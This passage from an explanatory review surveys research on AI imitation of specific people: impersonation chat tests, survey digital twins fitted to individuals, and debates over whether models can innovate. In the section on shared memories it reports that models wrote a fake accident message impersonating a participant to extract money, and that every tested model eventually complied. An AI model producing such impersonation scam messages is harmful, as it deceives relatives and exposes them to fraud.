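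Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the messages with retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged and adds relevant old messages to its prompt. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where length and tone matter, while retrieval helped most with opinions. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the right style, which mentioned mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval system's reply named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Systems that combined the two methods did best. Adding messages from up to about eight years back improved the best system's scores on automatic measures of overlap in wording. Adding still older messages made the scores level off and then decline slightly, possibly because people's style changes over time.

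The study covers one volunteer and a small model, so the ranking of the methods could differ for other people. However, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *IMPersona*, where models imitated 12 people. Each of the 114 judges knew the person being imitated and chatted for three minutes with either that person or a model. All but one of the models could search a "memory" of summaries of the person's past messages.

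| Who or what was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with sample messages and memory | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with sample messages and memory | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full set, no memory | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full set, with memory | 44% |
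| The real person | 71% |

A small model fine-tuned on one person's messages was much more convincing than far larger models prompted with only a sample conversation. GPT-4o's replies were too polished, and all the prompted models sounded too enthusiastic. The fine-tuned models instead changed the subject too abruptly. Real messages often refer to something that has just happened outside the chat, so a model trained on them may learn to jump between topics for no reason.

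The difference between the 42% and 44% averages is well within the margin of error, but memory had opposite effects on different kinds of topic. When the topic was personal, such as a favourite holiday, memory raised the judges' rating of how human the model seemed from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7. On topics such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it lowered the rating from 3.5 to 3.2. The models sometimes forced remembered details into a conversation that didn't call for them.

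Judges make mistakes in both directions. In nearly three in ten chats with the real person, an acquaintance decided that the person was a machine (last row of the table).

### The Personal Imitation Game

A judge who talks to one partner at a time has to remember how the real person writes. In Alan Turing's original imitation game of 1950, the judge questioned two candidates at once. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) revives this design in its Personal Imitation Game, where a judge, a target and an impersonator share a chat room for up to ten minutes. The judge knows who the target is and has to work out which of the two anonymous players is that person. The impersonator can be a machine or a human friend, so the game can compare how well each imitates the same person, which the other tests did not do.

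The players discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers wanted to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would end the game at once, so they warned players that asking personal questions unrelated to the topic would cost them the prize money. This rule makes the game livelier but also rules out the judge's most effective questions.

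Ten groups of three friends played first, without any AI. Judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not reliably better than chance. Knowing each other well did not consistently help the judges, since close friends are better both at spotting an impostor and at impersonating each other. In the closest group every judge guessed wrong, while in the next two closest every judge guessed right.

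Afterwards the players explained which cues they had used. The researchers sorted these into twelve types, but most groups relied on the same four: word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, how organised or responsible the player seemed, and how sociable the player seemed. The groups seldom mentioned a player's values or typing speed.

An AI system then imitated the lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro with no extra training. For every reply, its prompt included his scores on a personality test, his description of his own writing style, his 2,400-word autobiography and 50 extracts retrieved from an archive of 434,085 messages. The archive covered eleven years of his conversations with 2,949 people. An early version was polite and reserved when it could retrieve only from WhatsApp, which he used with his family, but flirted aggressively when it could retrieve only his messages on the dating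 app Tinder. An imitation of one person's style therefore has to adapt to whoever is reading.

Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for between two and thirteen years, played in pairs without knowing that an AI was involved. In one round, the system and a friend both pretended to be him, and the judge chose the system in 7 of 10 games. In another, the system competed against the author himself, and the judge chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

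The samples are too small to rank the real person first, the machine second and the friend third. Ten coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time, and twenty tosses split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 about 26% of the time. If judges really could pick out the author 65% of the time, it would take about 85 games to have an 80% chance of showing it. The results also don't show that the system was as good as the author.

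The conditions were not equal either. When the author played against the system, he was answering two chats at once, and his friends had already read the system's messages in an earlier round. Still, when asked at the end, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

Those who noticed something odd mostly complained that the system overdid it, using too many emojis and repeating "Yo bruh" in the same format. It had the right phrases but did not always use them when the author would. One friend pointed out that it wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a chat, when the author usually saves it for the end. Another had called the other players incompetent, and the system did not react, although the author would have been annoyed and pushed back.

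### What a shared memory tells a friend

One friend identified the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been on a bachelor party together. The system took part in the same conversation and did not react to the remark. A single mention of a trip can outweigh many well-placed emojis, and a standard rule of probability explains why:

`odds after a message = odds before × P(message | real person) / P(message | imitator)`

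Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a chat is with the real friend rather than an imitator that has read his messages. (The figures here are invented.) If the friend writes "let's gooooo" in 60% of his chats and the imitator does so in 50%, seeing the phrase raises the odds to only 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 55%. If the friend would bring up the bachelor party in 5% of chats and the imitator in 0.1%, a mention of the party raises the odds to 50 to 1, or 98%. Style is weak evidence because anyone with a few hundred messages can copy it, and the better the copy, the weaker the evidence. But if the imitator uses a phrase more often than the friend does, seeing it makes the imitator more likely.

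Retrieval should remove some of this advantage, since an archive may well mention the trip. Wellyanto and colleagues found that their system rarely used the old messages, even when they contained a relevant fact. Once it did bring up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, but to a friend who wasn't sure the author had ever been to New York. Besides having a record of an event, the system has to recognise when a friend would mention it and know which friend was there.

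Knowing the person helps a judge only if the judge uses that knowledge. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, friends and even siblings were easy to fool if they seldom texted the person, and texting frequency predicted accuracy better than closeness did. Judges could expose the model by asking where it was at that moment or about the latest Super Bowl halftime show, but not by asking outright whether it was an AI. A current model with web search could answer the halftime question, but it would still have to invent what the person had for lunch.

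All these judges also knew that they were looking for an impostor, but a parent who gets a message about a car accident has no such warning. When Shi and colleagues had Claude write as one of their participants, it produced such a message, claiming a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills. Every model they tested eventually complied with similar requests. It has since become easier to give a model the material it needs to imitate someone. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple messages and send new ones.

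Even a complete message archive has a systematic gap, because people mostly message each other when they are apart. Two friends who share a tent for a week may exchange no texts between arranging to meet at the station and sending each other photos afterwards. Asking about that week could help a judge tell either friend from a model, because the friends will remember it in detail and fine-tuning on their messages can't teach the model those details.

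## Predicting one person's survey answers

A survey is a stricter test of imitation than a conversation, where the imitator can change the subject and the result depends on who is judging. In a survey, the real person has already picked an option for each question, so researchers can compare a model's choices with that person's. A survey twin is a language model that receives one real person's earlier answers or interviews and has to answer new questions as that person would. Argyle and colleagues gave each silicon respondent a few lines of background and hoped to reproduce groups of voters, whereas a survey twin may receive dozens of pages about one individual. Its individual fidelity is how well it predicts how that individual's answers differ from the average.

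### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 adults chosen to resemble the US population. Each participant first talked for about two hours with an automated interviewer, which read out questions from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The interview began with the participant's life story and later covered subjects such as work, religion and race. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

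They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To build a twin, the researchers put the interview transcript in the prompt, told the model to answer exactly as this person would, and added up to four survey questions with their options. Other twins received the person's answers to the rest of the survey, both kinds of information, or only a short demographic description. No twin saw the answer it had to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 GSS questions that the interview had practically asked already, which left 150. These are the results from the November 2026 version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5:

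| Basis of the prediction | GSS answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics worked hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer, but an interview added nine points. Replacing the transcript with a list of its facts lowered the score by less than one point, so the interview helped the twins mainly through what people said and little through how they said it.

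Some answers were in the transcripts, even though the interviewer had not asked for them. Claude read the interviews of 200 participants and judged that the participants stated the answer to 10.5% of the GSS questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, someone who mentions having been on disability benefits for 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work. Claude found such clues for 70% of questions about facts and behaviour but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. On questions for which it found no clue, the interview twins still did about five points better than the demographic ones.

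The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided, for instance, how much of $5 to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The twins also came closer than people did to the choices that earn the most money.

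Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Dividing by a person's own consistency

People do not always repeat their own answers, so a twin can miss an answer that the person would have changed anyway. Park and colleagues therefore also calculated:

`normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's own consistency`

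If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later, and her twin predicts 68 of her original answers, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. A score of 1 means the twin predicts her answers as well as she repeats them.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the results of an earlier version of the study, which used GPT-4o. Normalised accuracy on the GSS was 0.83 with interviews and 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.74 with demographics alone. For the economic games it was 0.66, calculated from correlations.

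Guessing the most common answer to each GSS question, which requires no information about the person, scores about 0.75 (59.3 divided by 79.5), so the 0.74 for demographics does not mean that they capture three-quarters of a person. A more informative scale would set 0% at the score for the most common answer and 100% at the person's own consistency. On that scale, the newer twins would score about 5% with demographics, 50% with interviews, and 67% with interviews and survey answers.

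A person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a digital twin's accuracy. If someone's answer varies from day to day, a twin that always predicts their more likely answer can be right more often than the person repeats their own answer. Similarly, a model that gives every simulated respondent the same answer can outscore one that reproduces a country's real split.

### Nineteen new studies

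Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, obtained much weaker results with different questions. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms and luxury goods to the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part. They registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance. To create each person's digital twin, they put the person's whole record in GPT-4.1's prompt and had the model answer the same questions.

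Accuracy in the table below is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who also gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each outcome and then averaged the results.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
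|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's whole record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem. The best result, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output set to the minimum.

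The whole record improved the correlation without making the answers noticeably more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while twins with the whole record might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

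The researchers describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The most basic is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they represented. They were even closer to the answers of twins given only demographic information, which suggests stereotyping. The twins were also more accurate for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.

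The twins also leaned towards certain opinions. They were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they imitated. They were too rational, and tended to answer factual questions correctly when people got them wrong. People often stick with a preselected option. The twins did the same in a famous experiment, which was probably described in GPT-4.1's training data, but not in a newly designed one.

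Park and colleagues looked for similar distortions in their own twins. Demographic twins again agreed more often with the model's generic answers (75%) than with the person (61%), but twins with interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic answers (64%). The extra information also roughly halved seven of the eight statistical distortions they measured, such as too little variation, but it did not reduce the twins' excessive rationality in the economic games.

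### Splitting an answer into parts

A twin can score well on accuracy with little information about the person it imitates. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why by splitting each answer into parts. In an invented example, Nora rates jazz at 88 out of 100 and coriander at 17.

The item mean is the average human answer to a question. If the average person rates jazz at 50 and coriander at 60, Nora's deviations from the item means are +38 and −43.

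Part of each deviation is noise, because Nora would not give exactly the same ratings next month. If her ratings averaged 85 and 20 over many repetitions, the stable parts of her deviations would be +35 and −40, and the remaining +3 and −3 would be noise.

Nora may also rate most things a little higher than other people do. If her stable deviations average +5 over a long questionnaire, her general tendency is +5. The rest of her stable deviation on each question is the person-by-question part.

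| | Jazz | Coriander |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 50 | 60 |
| Nora's general tendency | +5 | +5 |
| Person-by-question part | +30 | −45 |
| Noise | +3 | −3 |
| Nora's answer | 88 | 17 |

A twin given the item means and Nora's general tendency, but nothing about her tastes, would predict 55 and 65. These predictions are five points closer to her answers than the item means on jazz and five points further away on coriander, so they are no more accurate overall.

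To measure the parts in real data, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They assumed that the noise on the two occasions was unrelated and equally large. The correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions then equals the stable share of the variation:

`stable share = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)`

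The stable share came to 61.2%, and the remaining 38.8% was noise. General tendency accounted for 6.4 percentage points of the stable share, and person-by-question differences accounted for 54.8. Most of the lasting differences between people in these data were therefore in how they responded to particular questions, and a general description of someone's character would capture little of this.

To score individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction, then squared the correlation between the two:

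`fidelity = correlation(answer − item mean, prediction − item mean)²`

Noise can't be predicted, so the highest possible score was 61.2%. Twins based on GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.3%. They recovered nearly a third of people's general tendencies but only about a tenth of the person-by-question part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that part, and would have recovered more if they were free of noise, so the twins' failure wasn't mainly due to people changing their minds. No twin could match that 58% on a question its person had never answered.

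The twins did contain some information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues scored the predictions from Peng and colleagues' studies this way and got 4.4%. When they randomly reassigned the predictions among participants in the same study, the score never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

### Competing with the average answer

Ahn and colleagues also compared four sets of released models or predictions with a simple baseline that predicted each person's answer to a question as the average of other people's answers. One set came from SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, and used a version of the open model Qwen trained on 170 of them and tested on the other 40. The accuracy measure varies between rows of the table, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

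| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Model's individual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| 2016 voter survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

In every row, the item mean (the average answer to a question) predicted people's answers more accurately than the language model did. The last row comes from Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis of four attitude questions in Argyle and colleagues' mock interviews, where GPT-3 saw eleven of a voter's answers and supplied the twelfth. GPT-3's individual fidelity here was the highest in the table, perhaps because the other answers revealed so much about the voter's politics, but the item mean was still slightly more accurate.

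This does not undermine GPT-3's predictions of votes, which the reanalysis left out. In 2020, predicting that everyone voted for Biden would have been right about 59% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-3. The average answer is a harder baseline to beat when most people answer similarly than when they split into two large groups.

The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the item mean uses other people's real answers to the same question, which a researcher has only after running the survey. A model has to estimate both the average answer and how far the individual deviates from it, and it loses accuracy whenever its average is wrong. But errors in the average explain little of the failure to tell people apart. When Ahn and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's deviations from its own average for each question in the 19 studies, individual fidelity rose only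 from 4.4% to 5.7%.

This matters little to a researcher who only wants a population average. In the 19 studies, the item means of GPT-4.1's answers and people's answers had a correlation of 0.77. But an accuracy score can mislead someone who uses it as evidence about individuals. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported the use of models as human substitutes. Six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six included the item mean as a baseline.

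### Why the interview twins did better

Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89.0%, but predicting the mean answer to each item for everyone reached 92.6%. A normalised accuracy of 0.86, like the one for interviews and survey answers on the GSS, therefore isn't enough to show that a twin's predictions reflect anything specific to its person.

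However, the interview twins passed a more demanding test, beating the most common answer to each GSS question by about ten points, and by 13.5 when they also had survey answers. GPT-4o with interviews also beat the most common answer, scoring 65.6% against 59.3%, so the advantage did not depend on a 2026 model. With demographics alone, GPT-4o scored only 56.2%.

Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the questions matched the information the twin had. A twin with the rest of someone's GSS answers might have to predict their view of sex between young teenagers when it already had their view of sex before marriage. Claude judged that the other survey answers stated or implied 54.8% of the answers the twins had to predict. In Peng and colleagues' studies, by contrast, a twin might have to predict someone's opinion of a hiring algorithm from a personality test and some pricing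 questions.

The economic games support this explanation. The interviews contained almost no information relevant to the games, and Park and colleagues' twins did no better than the average choice, as Ahn and colleagues would expect. The two teams' results are compatible because they tested different kinds of questions.

Studies have added to the confusion by calculating correlations in different ways. For several of their results, Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across the questions answered by one person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across the people who answered one question. As in the tests of moral norms by country, a twin can get a high correlation across questions just by giving higher answers to the questions that most people answer higher, even if it gives the same answers for every person.

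### Missing information and unused information

Twins could fail because a person's record doesn't contain the necessary information, or because the model can't use it. To find out how much information the records contain, Ahn and colleagues tried ridge regression, a standard statistical method. It predicts an answer from a weighted sum of a person's other answers and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. They estimated the weights from some participants' answers and used them to predict the answers of others.

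| Individual fidelity | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% |

The records therefore contained at least two to three times as much usable information as the models extracted. But ridge regression had an advantage, because it learned from other people's answers to the same question it was predicting. If people who save a lot of money also tend to dislike hiring algorithms, ridge regression can detect that link in the data, whereas a language model has to infer it from its training text.

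Even with this help, ridge regression explained only about a quarter of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500. Peng and colleagues trained a more flexible statistical method, which can also use combinations of answers, on up to 650 participants. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. A person's answers to more than 500 questions evidently leave out most of the information needed to predict their answer to an unrelated one, although a larger sample or a better method might find more. The flexible method had to be trained on about 180 people's answers to match the correlation that the twins achieved without such training.

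The twins' success also varied widely by topic. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, they recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of person-by-question variation. On 29 questions outside that task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7. Both sets had plenty of stable variation to predict, but Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the information needed for the 29 questions or the model had missed it.

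Whether fine-tuning helps a model use a person's record better depends on what the training includes. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the original questions, then tested it on the 19 new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its recovery of person-by-question variation fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. Its answers varied almost as much as people's did, but it had become worse at predicting who would differ in which way. In Twin-2K-500, training lowered the recovery from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5.

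Park and colleagues had more success by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. Its accuracy on the GSS rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study. A model trained the same way, but with demographics instead of interviews and survey answers, reached only 62.2%. Like ridge regression, the more accurate model was trained on other people's answers to the test questions.

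In the SocSci210 experiments, one fine-tuned model had an individual fidelity of 7.6% on the studies in its training data but only 0.7% on new ones, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini scored 1.8%. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model how people's backgrounds relate to their answers to questions it has seen, but this knowledge did not carry over to new questions.

### Household panels in Germany and the Netherlands

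The twins described so far relied on data that researchers had collected for the purpose. Kinzinger and Hartmann instead used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed people in Germany for 41 years and holds more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They built twins of 500 people with three downloadable models and tested the twins on 183 questions they held back.

The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best average correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann also calculated the correlation across people, so predicting the average answer to each question could not have produced it. The correlation is probably higher because the panel's questions overlap more, since a household's income, work and possessions are closely related. The twins predicted well only when given much of the record, although the least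 informative quarter of the questions added little. With the full record, a plain sequence of past questions and answers gave more accurate predictions than a written summary of the person, which suggests that summaries lose useful details.

Results from the Netherlands were less encouraging. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. They gave three models 34 background facts about each person, along with answers from before 2023, and had them predict later answers. In each of two tests, they used 500 people. In the test on the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4's exact matches rose only slightly as it received more information:

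| Information given to GPT-5.4 | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 47.8% |
| Background facts | 50.7% |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% |
| The same, with the most relevant earlier answers added | 53.1% |

The best of the three models, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 53.6%. Some of the errors must come from people changing their answers over the years, but without a retest we can't say how many.

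The same information improved the overall distribution of answers much more, cutting the distance between GPT-5.4's distributions and the human ones by about 40%. The twins were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike, and for people whose answers were common. They did worst with rare answers, which are often what make a person distinctive. Jia and colleagues also sorted people into groups with similar answers, then did the same with the twins. In nearly every test, the two groupings had almost nothing in common.

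### How much of the missing part is experience

The person-by-question part is only a proxy for lifetime experience. It includes every stable difference between people that isn't captured by the item means or each person's general tendencies, whatever the cause. Nora may love jazz because her father played it to her every Sunday, which is lifetime experience, or because everyone in her neighbourhood listened to it, which is closer to culture. Her dislike of coriander may be partly genetic. If she misreads a question the same way each time, the effect on her answers is also included in this part.

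Experience can also affect the other parts of an answer. A childhood in care might make someone more negative about nearly everything, which would show up as a general tendency. A war that a whole country lived through could shift the item mean. So the finding that models recover a tenth of the person-by-question part doesn't show how much of the effect of people's experiences they capture. None of these studies traced people's answers to their causes.

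Jia and colleagues found that the twins' answers were distributed most like people's on family, politics and religion, and least like them on personality, social life and leisure. They think this is because the last three topics depend more on lived experience and on how people see themselves. That is plausible, but this comparison looked at distributions of answers and did not test whether particular experiences had shaped the answers.

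Interviews can supply some of the missing experience. Park and colleagues' interview twins predicted answers about people's backgrounds, work, religion and well-being better than their survey twins did, though the survey twins did better on attitudes. But an interview helps only if the relevant experience comes up. The man who once missed the last train to the hospital could talk for two hours about his job, his church and his children without mentioning that he missed it.

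## Learning values and skills from experience instead of text

An interview transcript or a message archive contains only what somebody has put into words. People also learn by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. Children do this long before they can read. A model trained only on text receives the results of other people's learning without doing any of this itself.

### A hot cup and no sleeve

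In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish between imitation, which passes on what others already know, and innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They argue that language models can help to tell the two apart. If a model trained on text can do something, imitation must be enough to learn it. A skill that the model lacks may require innovation, although the model might also have failed because it was too small or badly trained.

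In one experiment, people had to solve practical problems without the usual tool, such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, which goes with a sleeve but wouldn't help; a plant pot, which looks nothing like a sleeve but could hold the cup; or an irrelevant succulent. In a second task with the same objects, they chose the one that goes best with a sleeve. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

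| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |

The researchers asked the same questions of five language models, including two successors of GPT-3 and an early version of Claude. The models were almost as good as people at matching objects, but much worse at solving the problems, where they tended to pick the coffee lid again. This suggests the models relied on which words occur together, since always picking the associated object would get every matching question right and every problem wrong. The preprint gives no percentages for the models, so it is hard to tell how far behind people they were.

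Yiu and colleagues also tested an image generator, DALL-E 2, in case the language models had failed only because the problems were visual. It drew common tools in use reasonably well, but when the caption named an unusual tool, it could not fit the objects together in a way that would work. This failure differs from the language models' because the caption had already supplied the idea of using that tool.

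A newer model might well choose the plant pot, but this would be weaker evidence of innovation because the researchers have published the example, and the answer could have been in the model's training data.

### Finding out how a machine works

Another set of experiments used a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. The researchers invented the machine so that nobody could rely on what they already knew, as they could with a light switch. Sometimes a single blicket started the machine, and sometimes it took a combination.

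The same observation supports different conclusions under different rules. Suppose the machine lights up with a red and a blue block on it. If one blicket is enough to light it, either block or both could be blickets. If the machine needs two, both blocks must be blickets. A child who doesn't know the rule can try each block alone. If either one lights the machine, one blicket is enough. If neither does, the machine needs two.

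Four-year-olds explored the machine without instructions, worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to make it go. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models, including versions of GPT and Google's PaLM, and asked them, for example, whether the red block was a blicket. The models struggled to work out the rule.

This result doesn't show that a learner has to handle the blocks. The models received the outcomes of the children's own experiments and still failed to draw the right conclusions, so a model that reasoned better might succeed from the written record alone. But the children also had to choose which experiment to try next, and a model that receives only other people's results gets no practice at choosing.

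### Models as cultural technologies

Yiu and colleagues see language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print, libraries and internet search. They conclude that people should stop asking how intelligent a model is, as if it were an individual. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes the process by which culture passes from mind to mind. The printing press fits this definition, but the steam engine does not, even though it changed culture enormously.

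In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also compare language models with markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and producers know into one number, which anyone can use without knowing how the product is made. A language model similarly condenses text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's outputs. The comparison also implies that models will be less accurate in rarer situations. Survey twins fit this pattern, since they did worst on people with unusual answers.

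Other claims made for the thesis go further. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu told the Association for Psychological Science that models can summarise conventional wisdom but cannot change or improve it as a young human can. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* claims that in a world where only birds can fly, a language model asked for a flying machine would never come up with an aeroplane. Farrell and colleagues write that more data and computing power will not turn large models into intelligent agents, because the models have no conception of truth and falsity. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still calls it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

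### Proofs that were in no library

Mathematics offers a way to test the claim about conventional wisdom, because a proof of an open problem can't already be in the training text. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that dates from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

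`determinant = ad − bc`

`permanent = ad + bc`

For larger tables, both formulas combine a huge number of products and differ only in that the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so the work needed to calculate the determinant of an n-by-n table grows only as a power of n. The new theorem establishes that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it requires eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

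In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) calls this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. The result refutes the claim that AI models cannot improve on what people already know, at least in mathematics.

Anthropic's proof counts as an innovation by the standard of Yiu and colleagues, even if it only recombines existing ideas, as a skeptic could argue. They designed their study to test the use of familiar objects for new purposes, and they counted the plant pot as an innovation. The proof likewise puts a method from the mathematician Volker Strassen to a new use. It splits the problem into two cases with a variant of that method, then settles one with an argument about the rank of a matrix and the other by diagonalization, a technique that Fortnow surveyed in 2000.

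People did supply the question and the techniques, and Fortnow expects this to limit what AI can do next. He thinks the related problem of P versus NP is still far out of reach because nobody has a good approach to it. That obstacle applies to people as much as to machines, and recent forecasts of what AI can't do have a poor record. OpenAI found a faster way to multiply matrices in October 2026. In another post on Fortnow's blog, the writer admits never having considered that someone might prove the method optimal. Within weeks, OpenAI had proved that any method built from the four basic operations of arithmetic needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, which matches the growth rate of OpenAI's method.

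The strongest part of the original thesis concerns models that only imitate, and current models do more than that. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The two kinds of training have different goals:

`imitation: maximise the average of log P(the next word a person wrote)`

`reinforcement: maximise the average reward for the model's own answers`

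Suppose 1,000 web pages give the wrong answer to a problem and ten give the right one. Imitation pushes a model towards the wrong answer. If a program can check answers, reinforcement learning can counter this by rewarding only correct ones, even if no page contains the right answer. A checker is also useful after training, because a model can submit a proof, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's proof passed a computer check in the language Lean, but Fortnow doesn't describe how Anthropic trained its model, so it is unclear how much of the success came from reinforcement learning.

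A model that works with a proof checker is like the child with the blicket machine, since both get feedback when an attempt is wrong. This supports Yiu and colleagues' view that discovering truths takes more than passing on what others have written, but not Gopnik's suggestion, in an email to Big Think, that AI would need a body and experiments on the real world. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that artificial systems might one day seek out truths, but thought that all of them were still very far from human abilities.

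Mathematics may be a special case because answers are quick and easy to check. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson in 2026, said that AI had progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field. They also discussed why real-world tasks don't fit easily into this kind of training, and why it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough. No program can check whether a daughter should take a job abroad or stay near her widowed father. To learn values from experience, a model needs another source of feedback, and one candidate is how people behave.

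### Learning generosity from a cooking game

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer specifies the rewards and the program finds behaviour that earns them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a set of rewards that would make observed behaviour sensible. If a woman regularly walks past a cheap café to reach an expensive one, a program might conclude that she values better coffee, or perhaps a quieter room.

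Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Culturally-attuned AI* to test whether a program could learn a cultural group's values by watching its members. They recruited 300 US residents online, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had found Latinos in the United States to be more collectivist on average.

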